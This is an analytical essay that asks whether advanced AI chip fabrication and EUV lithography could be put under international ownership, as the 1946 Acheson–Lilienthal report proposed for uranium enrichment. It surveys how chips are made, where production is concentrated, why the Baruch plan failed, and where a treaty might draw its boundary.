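# Placing advanced chip fabrication under international control, on the model of uranium enrichment

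## How AI chips are made and what reserving their manufacture would mean

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Factories called fabs make these chips on thin discs of silicon, and the most advanced fabs depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Under international control, a body set up by several states, rather than private firms or single governments, would own or run the fabs, the machines or both. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American government study, proposed similar international ownership of the dangerous steps in producing nuclear material. From the 1970s, groups of states jointly owned plants for one of those steps, uranium enrichment.

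Proposals of this kind focus on chips because they are the part of AI that governments can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, while computing hardware is tangible, countable and made by a very concentrated supply chain. Developers also need a lot of hardware. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 AI chips, and the number used for a typical frontier model was already rising then. The amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, known as compute, is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

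### From design to data centre

A chip begins with a design firm such as Nvidia. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, model the circuit logic, and use specialised software to turn that logic into a physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Most design firms own no chip factory, or fab, and they design each chip for one manufacturing process, following rules that the fab supplies. Changing fabs is therefore slow. C.C. Wei, chair of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of chips to other firms' designs, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that adopting a process and bringing it to volume production takes about five years.

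Mask makers turn the finished layout into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab then builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle. The fab deposits a thin film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and developing the coating leaves gaps where the pattern was. Etching removes the film under the gaps, and a wash removes the rest of the coating. At some layers the fab also fires impurities into the silicon to change how it conducts. The first layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and later layers form the metal wiring between them. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, the whole sequence takes hundreds of steps and produces trillions of transistors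 on a wafer at once.

Good figures for how long a wafer spends in the fab are hard to find. A blog post by the staffing firm ALKU, *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*, gives 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 for advanced processes. The wafer then goes for testing, and a saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies. The research group Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for this. Some dies fail, and the share that work is called the yield.

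A working processor die needs memory close by before it can be used as an AI chip, because it does nothing useful while it waits for data. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies linked by vertical connections, and memory companies make it in their own fabs. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. In the most common method, TSMC's CoWoS, both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that has wires but no transistors, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*. Nvidia's H100 puts one processor beside six memory stacks in this way. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks by Epoch AI's estimate, so a chip takes roughly half a year to go from blank wafer to finished product. Server makers then fit four to eight chips into a machine about the size of two cabin bags, and data centres install those machines by the thousand.

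AI chips need processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging, but AI uses different shares of the world's supply of each. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor output. The rest of that output went into phones, laptops and other products. AI's share has probably grown since, but whoever took over the most advanced fabs would also be taking over a good part of the consumer electronics industry.

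### What lithography does, and why finer is better

Lithography sets how small the pattern can be. The finest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres in its most advanced form, with an NA of 1.35. That works out at about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33 on the standard machines, which gives about 12. A fab can get below the DUV limit by splitting one fine pattern across several exposures, but every extra exposure costs time and adds a chance of misalignment.

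An EUV machine makes its light by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser. Air and glass both absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. Metavert's *Semiconductor Fabrication* puts the price of a machine above $350 million, which is closer to the price of the newest model than of the standard one. A few machines can support the production of many chips. Before TSMC's 3-nanometre process reached volume production, SemiAnalysis expected it to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer, and calculated that ten machines could support about 15,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded thirty usable AI dies, those ten machines could support production of the 25,000 chips used for GPT-4 in less than two days, provided that memory and packaging kept up.

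Finer patterns let a chip do more calculation with the same electricity. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a small store of electric charge. The energy this takes is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (the size of that store) and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires between them have a lower C. Better-shaped transistors also switch reliably at a lower V, which has a larger effect because V is squared. Voltage has fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so each generation now saves less energy than it once did, but the savings are still large. TSMC advertises power savings of over 30 percent for its N3E process against the older N5, and a further 36 percent for N2P against N3E at the same speed. Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels for generations and have long since stopped matching any physical dimension. Together, TSMC's figures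 imply that the same circuit at the same speed would draw about 45 percent of the power it drew two generations earlier, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could do a little more than twice the work.

These are the manufacturer's own numbers, and design has improved AI chips more than shrinkage has. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Nvidia estimate that over a decade physical shrinkage made its chips 2.5 times faster at running AI models, while design changes, such as calculating with less precise numbers, made them 400 times faster. A second estimate in their report, which leaves out the move to less precise numbers, puts the gains at 4.9 times from shrinkage and 7.2 times from design. By either estimate, a country without access to the newest fabs could still improve its chips through better design.

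### Why a fab costs tens of billions of dollars

In November 2026 TSMC applied for tax relief on a possible new fab in Brazos County, Texas. The fab would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). Construction would run from 2027 to 2031, and the plant would employ a little over 2,000 people (WinFuture, *TSMC-Planungen*, 2026), or about one person for every $11 million invested. TSMC has not made a final decision and may build in Arizona instead.

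Most of the money goes on machines because each of those hundreds of steps needs specialised equipment, and a fab needs many copies of each machine to keep wafers moving. The building is also expensive because it has to keep dust and vibration away from patterns a few dozen atoms wide. SemiWiki reports Wei's rule of thumb that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC gives a total of five to seven years for its next generation, including the development of the process itself.

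A leading fab falls behind within a few years, so its owner has to keep investing. TSMC set its capital budget for 2026 alone at $60 billion to $64 billion. On 4 December 2026, it announced another $100 billion for the United States, on top of the $265 billion already planned, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). An international owner would have to match spending on this scale every year to keep its plants at the leading edge.

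### Enrichment, and the proposal in its plainest form

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with a few percent of uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Raising that share, which is called enrichment, is hard because the two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by only about one percent. A modern plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which shifts the proportion slightly. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and a plant that has taken natural uranium to 4 percent has already done about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90 percent. Mining the ore and making fuel rods are fairly ordinary industries by comparison. A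 state that wants a bomb without enriching uranium must breed plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel.

Under an equivalent arrangement for chips, an international body would own or run the most advanced fabs, the supply of EUV machines, or both. States and companies would be free to do everything else, including designing chips, making older kinds, packaging them, building data centres and training models. The reserved stage, which only the international body may own or carry out, would be leading-edge fabrication (chipmaking with the newest processes in volume production) or the lithography it depends on.

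The literature on governing AI through compute offers little help with the details of international control over fabs. Sastry and colleagues list twelve illustrative mechanisms, including an international chip registry, reporting of large training runs and limits on how chips connect to one another, but they don't include international ownership of fabs. The closest mechanism is a joint AI project between countries, which would pool the use of chips but not their manufacture.

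### Owning, operating, inspecting and restricting sales

"International control" can refer to four different powers over a plant, and a body could hold any one of them without the others.

A fab's owner does not need to know how to make a chip. The owner holds title to the plant, takes the profits, bears the losses, and decides whether to expand, sell or shut it.

Operating a fab means running the machines day to day. The operator's staff set the recipes, know whose design is on which wafer, and would be the first to notice if wafers went missing. The owner and operator can be different parties. For example, the US government owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and a contractor runs it. In chipmaking, the operator's skill may be scarcer than the owner's money. When Samsung and TSMC both began mass production of 3-nanometre chips in 2022, Samsung's reported yield was 10 to 20 percent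 and TSMC's was 60 to 80 percent, according to figures that Grunewald and Phenicie collected, even though Samsung was experienced and well equipped. An international body that bought a fab but lost its engineers would get few working chips from it.

Inspection is the right to enter a facility, count and measure what is there, and report the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects enrichment plants owned by states and companies. Its inspectors can report missing material, but they do not decide how much a plant produces and cannot order it to stop. An inspector at a fab might count wafers and check machine logs under the same limits.

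A government can restrict sales without any presence at the plant, by forbidding sellers under its authority to supply certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold and of much chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in 2023. The American rules also cover advanced chips that foreign fabs make with American tools. These controls have had an effect. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China's process for making processors three to five years behind TSMC's, and attributes the gap to poor access to EUV machines and the better DUV machines. But the states that impose the controls are not accountable to anyone else for how they use them, and the buyers they shut out have no say.

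TSMC owns and operates its fabs in Taiwan. The United States restricts who may buy the most advanced chips, and no international body inspects the fabs' output. Reserving fabrication for international control would take ownership, operation or both away from TSMC.

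## Why the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report wanted ownership rather than inspection

The argument that an international body should own dangerous plants, and not merely inspect them, took shape within months of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for talks on atomic energy at the new United Nations. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and three executives from Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. They worked for a little over seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946) recounts that they started by trying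 to make inspection work and ended up agreeing unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

The Acheson–Lilienthal report's first objection to relying on inspection was that peaceful and military atomic work use the same plants and materials for most of the process. Under the obvious plan in 1946, every state would have promised not to build bombs while it carried on developing atomic power, and international inspectors would have checked that it kept its word. Suppose such a treaty let a state run a plutonium-producing reactor for power but forbade it to put the plutonium in a bomb. The reactor would look the same before and after the state broke its promise. An inspector would have to judge what the operators intended, and the step from lawful to unlawful use is so small that there may be little to see until it is too late.

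Inspectors would also have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, because material could go missing at any of them and the consultants thought no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, the type then enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as people elsewhere would.

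Inspectors would also need to know at least as much as any clever operator they hoped to catch, and atomic technology was changing fast. A state that found a new way to enrich uranium could hide the plant from inspectors who had never heard of the method. Only an organisation that did its own research could keep up, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would join one that only audited and looked for bad faith. They compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

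The Acheson–Lilienthal report put the most weight on rivalry between states, which it called "the heart of the difficulty". A government that sees its rival running plutonium reactors cannot be sure that the rival will keep its promise not to build a bomb. That fear gives both governments a reason to start secret programmes of their own. Competition for scarce uranium would make things worse, and every visit by inspectors would be a public challenge to a nation's good faith. The report concluded that no inspectorate, however skilled, could cope while states were free to run plants that brought them close to a bomb.

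*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that only part of this argument is technical and that much of it rests on predictions about people and politics. At least one of those predictions was too pessimistic, since by 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had professional inspectors who specialised in tracking nuclear material. But the point about lawful and unlawful use doesn't depend on the inspectors' morale, because an expert who finds everything in order today cannot vouch for what the owner will do with the plant next month.

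### What to reserve and what to leave open

The consultants did not want the international body to own everything, because they thought a complete monopoly would disrupt ordinary industry, breed the same resentment as mass inspection, and cut the body off from outside experts who might correct its mistakes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore sets out a rule for deciding which activities are dangerous. An activity is dangerous if the plant, as built or after subtle alterations, solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, even if a bomb-maker would still have to solve the other two. The three problems are getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making a weapon from that. Work with quantities far too small for a weapon does not count as dangerous.

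| Activity | Who may do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International body only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium by any known method | International body only | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | International body only | Produces bomb material |
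| Research and development on atomic explosives | International body only | Solves the problem of making the weapon |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and companies, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and companies, under licence and supervision | Diverting the fuel would be conspicuous and slow |

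The consultants believed operators could "denature" fuel, or spoil it for use in bombs, by mixing in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different mass). The large power reactors were the marginal case. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They still considered these reactors important because they opened about half of any future atomic power industry to states and companies. The other half would come from the international body's own plutonium reactors, which would produce useful power as a by-product.

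The reserved activities begin at the mine because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium. Rich ores of both seemed to occur only in special geological conditions, and neither had much commercial use. The consultants wrote that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could be had from clay or iron. They wanted a boundary that would hold for a decade or two, and they expected to have to move it as knowledge advanced.

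The Acheson–Lilienthal report was too optimistic about the geology of uranium. Wu reports that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. That weakened the case for control at the mine, but ore from a new deposit still had to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor before it could be used in a bomb.

### A plant that is itself a breach

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the uranium deposits, mine and refine the ore, and build, own and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. No state or company could lawfully do any of these things. If a government opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. The consultants called this a "red light". An inspector would only need to find out whether a plant existed and who ran it, which is much easier than working out its purpose.

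Ownership was also meant to deal with the other weaknesses of inspection. States could no longer lawfully race each other for uranium. The Authority's staff would learn the technology by running it, and the chance to build something new would attract better scientists than police work could. An engineer who came to advise on a licensed reactor would also be inspecting it. The Authority could choose processes that were easy to audit and avoid mining ore deposits that were hard to audit. It would lease fuel to states rather than sell it, and the lease would give its staff a right of entry.

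Under international ownership, the discovery of a secret mine or plant would be conclusive proof of a violation, but someone would still have to find it. The consultants proposed geological surveys, and suggested that the Authority might take its suspicions to an international court, which could then ask the state concerned to admit inspectors. But they relied mostly on scale. They judged that a secret programme running all the way from ore to bombs would involve so many large and unusual projects that no state could conceal the whole effort. According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, James Conant and General Leslie Groves, thought the draft played down inspection too much. The UN's negotiators later found secret plants one of the hardest problems to settle.

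Most of the clarity comes from the ban on national plants, and a treaty banning all enrichment would be just as clear. The consultants also wanted the Authority to run plants because they thought that atomic energy was too useful to suppress and that a body that ran nothing would soon know too little to detect evasion. An international plant therefore loses much of its value as a safeguard if national plants of the same kind remain legal, as they did alongside the multinational enrichment plants of the 1970s.

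### Seizure and warning time

Every plant has to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it. The consultants accepted that the Authority could not stop this, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The Authority's charter would probably have to set the distribution. Plants would be allotted to countries first by strategic balance and then by demand for electricity, although each host could choose the site within its borders.

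The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb-grade material as small as was economical, so that a government that seized a plant would get material for only a few bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that such a government would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, so other states would have most of that year to respond.

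If one country seized the plants on its soil, others could use the warning time to negotiate or threaten, but the consultants acknowledged that those countries could also seize their own plants and prepare for atomic war. At worst, then, the plan would lead to an arms race from a roughly even start, which is better than a surprise attack. But the plan offers less protection to a country with no plant on its soil, and it puts a working plant and trained people within reach of every host government.

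The balance would also take years to build. In 1946 all the large plants and all the bombs were in the United States. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position. This advantage made the transition look worse to the Soviet government.

### Denaturing

Both kinds of licensed reactor depended on denaturing, which meant adding an isotope that was supposed to make the plutonium or uranium-235 unsuitable as an explosive but leave it usable as fuel. Nobody could remove the isotope by ordinary chemistry. A state that wanted to recover the bomb material would need a separation plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

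Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had made atomic fuel safe. Within two weeks of the report's publication, the Department of State (1946) issued a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A state that already had such plants would need only months. They therefore warned against relying on denaturing to provide even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that in some cases denatured material would still explode, though much less powerfully.

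Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, told delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Wu found that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice by 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, state that it is not technically possible.

That is too sweeping for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel today is uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further, although most of the separation work is already done. Plutonium is the worse case, because weapon designers can use even the isotope mixture that ordinary power reactors produce.

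Diluting uranium gives protection only as long as states have no enrichment plants, and diluting plutonium gives little protection at all. Many of the reactors the consultants had hoped to leave open would therefore count as dangerous under their own rule. The Authority would have had to take over far more of the industry or supervise it much more closely, which the consultants had been trying to avoid.

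### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority and its control of the most dangerous plants, but he changed the plan in three ways. First, states that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Second, mining could stay in national or private hands under the Authority's supervision, after mining executives and an engineer on Baruch's team had argued that international ownership of mines was unworkable. Third, the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn a great deal early on while giving up little, and could still walk away.

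Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946 with a proposal that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. The Security Council veto would stay. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", arguing that the owner would end up interfering in a country's internal affairs. The consultants had expected ownership to be less intrusive than a large force of inspectors, but the Soviet government saw a foreign-run industry on its territory as a serious intrusion too. It didn't accept thorough inspection either. Its later proposals allowed periodic visits to declared plants but, in the view of most other delegations, did almost nothing about secret ones.

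In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Security Council could not agree on it and sent it back. The commission declared an impasse in May 1948, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure of the talks "overdetermined": the two governments distrusted each other, their interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. A plan based on inspection would probably have failed as well, so the failure is not a test of the argument for ownership. The talks do show that a state without the technology will look closely at when the state that has it must give up its lead.

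### Conditions for a reserved stage

Barnard and colleagues wrote about uranium and offered no test for other technologies, but they listed six criteria for a plan of control, including early and unambiguous danger signals and reasonable security for each nation if the plan collapsed. Those criteria, their case against inspection, and the problems with denaturing imply that a stage of production is worth reserving only under the following conditions.

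1. Every practical route to the danger passes through the stage, and no substitute is likely for a decade or two.
2. Inspectors can recognise the stage from the plant and its materials, without having to judge what the operator intends.
3. The activities left to states and companies cannot produce the danger by themselves, even after modest alterations.
4. Those open activities are valuable enough, and the terms for obtaining the reserved product fair enough, that states will accept the loss of the rest.
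5. No state or company may lawfully run a plant of the reserved kind, so that the existence of one is already a breach.
6. A secret plant would need so much material, equipment and skilled labour that other states would probably notice it.
7. After a visible breach or seizure, the offender still needs a long time to gain a usable advantage. The consultants expected a year or more, and only if stocks were small.
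8. The plants and stocks are spread so that no host gains a lead by seizing those on its soil. This has to hold tolerably well during the transition too, or the states that start out behind will not join.
9. The owner is good enough at the technology to run the plants, notice new ways around the boundary, and move the boundary when it no longer fits.

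## What counts as leading-edge chipmaking and who does it

A treaty that reserved leading-edge fabrication for an international body would have to specify which factories it covered. The usual definition, chipmaking with the newest processes in volume production, isn't precise enough for that. Manufacturers name their own processes and introduce a new one every two to three years.

### What the names mean

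Process names are only labels. The finest wires on a "3-nanometre" chip are more than 20 nanometres apart. In 2021 Intel started calling its improved 10-nanometre process "Intel 7", because its transistor density was about the same as that of its rivals' 7-nanometre processes. TSMC's "4-nanometre" processes are variants of its 5-nanometre one, and the company counts them in the same generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. A company could try to get round a treaty that banned national production "at 5 nanometres or below" by renaming its process. Negotiators would do better to specify something measurable, such as the spacing of the finest wires or the number of transistors per square millimetre. Specialist laboratories already measure both by cutting open finished chips and examining them under an electron microscope.

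The frontier also moves. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, 5 in 2020, 3 in late 2022 and 2 in late 2025. It still classes all four as "advanced", although the 7-nanometre process is now eight years old. TSMC (2026) reported that these four generations brought in 77 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026: 3 percent from 2-nanometre, 30 percent from 3-nanometre, 33 percent from 5-nanometre and 11 percent from 7-nanometre.

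A treaty that took "newest" literally would miss most AI chips. A new process leaves more defects on the wafer, and large dies suffer most from them. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of 82 percent, and an AI processor of 8 square centimetres would have a yield of only 20 percent. Phone companies therefore tend to adopt a new process first. In late 2025 TSMC was making phone processors for Apple and MediaTek at 3 nanometres while it made Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips at 4. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometre process, but by then TSMC had moved on to 2. A treaty that reserved only 2-nanometre production in mid-2026 would have left both of these Nvidia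 generations in private hands.

### Who makes the chips, the memory and the machines

Writers often say that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, but rarely explain what the percentage measures. Epoch AI estimates world output from TSMC's by assuming that TSMC does about 90 percent of fabrication at 3 to 5 nanometres, but gives no source for that share. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also gives "roughly 90 percent", citing a 2024 magazine article, and doesn't specify whether this refers to wafers, chips or revenue. A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association has a better-defined figure. It found that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres in 2019. However, that figure is for Taiwan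 as a whole rather than TSMC alone, and Intel has since built up its own production in that range.

TSMC makes a larger share of AI chips than of advanced logic chips overall. The trade site Design & Reuse says it makes "essentially 100%" of the logic chips in AI data centres, including the processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft design. This can't include the AI chips that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces for Huawei. The evidence supports the estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of all advanced logic chips, though that figure is quite uncertain, and nearly 100 percent of AI processors outside China.

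Samsung and Intel make most of the remaining advanced logic. Intel already uses ASML's newest type of EUV machine on some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. The machine is called High-NA because its optics gather a wider cone of light. Two memory companies, SK hynix and Micron, also use EUV machines in volume production. The trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering counts only these five companies, and expects Rapidus, a Japanese consortium, to become the sixth in 2027.

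The number of plants is also small, though it depends on what counts as one. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, includes a draft treaty. Its notes estimate that only two or three plants run TSMC's 5-nanometre process, on which the company has made most AI chips. One of these, Fab 18 in Tainan, has several production buildings, each of which another company might call a fab. TSMC also makes 4-nanometre chips at its first fab in Arizona.

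All of these companies buy their EUV machines from ASML, which sold 48 in 2025, including four High-NA machines, and 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to raise that by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and is considering another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. In October it warned that its planned supply would still fall short of demand in both years (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

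Counts of the EUV machines in use are less reliable. The website Live in the Future gives about 280, which seems plausible from a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres over the year that supplied 2025's chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres, and 5-nanometre wafers need fewer EUV exposures. At that rate, those wafers would have needed at most about 195 machines, which leaves some for memory production and research.

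The four largest AI chip designers used about 12 percent of those wafers, so based on the same figures, fewer than 25 of these machines running full-time could have printed all of their processors for 2025. ASML also upgrades machines that customers already have, and its NXE:3800E prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. An inspector who only counted machines could therefore miss a large increase in capacity.

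Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. In May 2026 all three were effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63 percent of the four big chip designers' spending on components, while processor dies made up only 13 to 14 percent.

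TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, but has been able to expand it much faster. Its CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Epoch AI's Components Explorer puts the four designers' share of this capacity at roughly 80 to 85 percent after TSMC's expansion, below its other estimate of over 90 percent for 2025.

### Why so few companies can do it

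Cost has driven many companies out of leading-edge chipmaking. A fab loses money unless it runs nearly full, because most of its costs are fixed. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). A smaller company has to buy much the same equipment and develop a similar process, but has fewer wafers to spread the cost over. GlobalFoundries, then one of TSMC's main competitors, gave up its 7-nanometre project in 2018 for this reason.

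Memory companies have faced the same costs with less predictable prices. High prices encourage all of them to build fabs, which open years later at about the same time, and prices collapse. CNAS reports that these cycles reduced the number of significant memory producers from over 20 in the 1990s to three main ones today. The survivors are now cautious about expanding and invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI was rising.

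Money alone wouldn't be enough to catch up, because even very small error rates compound over hundreds of steps. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each one succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 61 percent of chips come out working. At 99.99 percent per step, 95 percent do. Engineers gain the last fraction of a percent by running wafers, tracing the failures and adjusting the recipes, so the company with the most orders learns the fastest. Its higher yields bring it more customers. Samsung's poor early yields at 3 nanometres suggest that even an experienced company with the same machines can fall well behind.

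ASML's monopoly took decades to build. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, worked on EUV in the 2000s but never brought a production machine to market. ASML shipped an early EUV machine in 2010 and its first for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The High-NA version took almost ten years of work, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and the company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought stakes totaling 23 percent of ASML and helped fund some of the earlier research. So companies from three countries have already owned part of ASML together, though only as minority shareholders.

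ASML in turn relies on specialised suppliers. The German company Zeiss is its only source of the mirrors for EUV machines, and ASML owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers that vaporise the tin. heise online's *Lithography systems* names both companies as limits on how fast ASML can raise output. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and a new competitor would have to win over or replace the most specialised of them. Buying ASML would not give an international body control of Zeiss or Trumpf.

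### Where to draw the boundary

A good boundary for international control would cover Nvidia's A100 and leave out Apple's A18. The A100, released in 2020, is an AI chip that TSMC made on its first 7-nanometre process, using only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s. SMIC now makes Huawei's AI chips on a process of the same class, also without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The A18 is a phone processor that TSMC makes with EUV on a more advanced 3-nanometre process.

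#### By process generation

If the treaty reserved logic production in the 5-nanometre generation and newer for an international body, it would cover TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and later Rapidus. The body would also take over the manufacture of most new phone and laptop processors, along with many server and networking chips. This boundary is both too broad and too narrow, because it covers Apple's A18 phone processor and leaves out Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip used to train AI models.

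Moving the line back to 7 nanometres would cover the A100 and SMIC's equivalents. It would also increase the amount of ordinary production covered, since the reserved share of TSMC's wafer revenue would rise from 66 to 77 percent.

Any fixed line covers more of the industry each year as ordinary products move to newer processes. TSMC expects capacity for its 2-nanometre process and the one after it to grow by 70 percent a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If the treaty moved the line forward, it would release older processes, including those used to make Blackwell chips, to states and companies. The body would have to choose between owning a growing share of the electronics industry and giving up plants that can make powerful AI chips.

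#### By tool

A treaty could instead put any fab that uses EUV under international control. An inspector could apply this rule easily, since an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and only one company makes them. The rule would cover all five current EUV users. Besides the phone and laptop processors, the international body would take over production of a good deal of ordinary computer memory, because memory companies increasingly use EUV to make it.

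This boundary misclassifies the two chips in the same way. The A100 falls outside it because DUV can still reach 7 nanometres at a tolerable cost. ASML's best DUV machines can print features of 38 nanometres in one exposure, slightly finer than the rough formula for resolution suggests, so the lines in a pattern repeat every 76 nanometres at best. Interleaving two patterns halves that distance to 38 nanometres, which is enough for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, whose finest wires are about 40 nanometres apart. The 5-nanometre generation needs wires about 30 nanometres apart, which requires still more patterns and makes errors more likely.

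A state limited to A100-class chips would be at a real disadvantage, but it could make up for much of it by using more chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and the newer B200 at about 2,250 trillion. Matching one B200 would take about seven A100s and nearly three times the electricity. Chinese companies struggle to make A100-class chips economically without EUV, according to CEIAS, but a government that wanted them badly enough could accept the cost.

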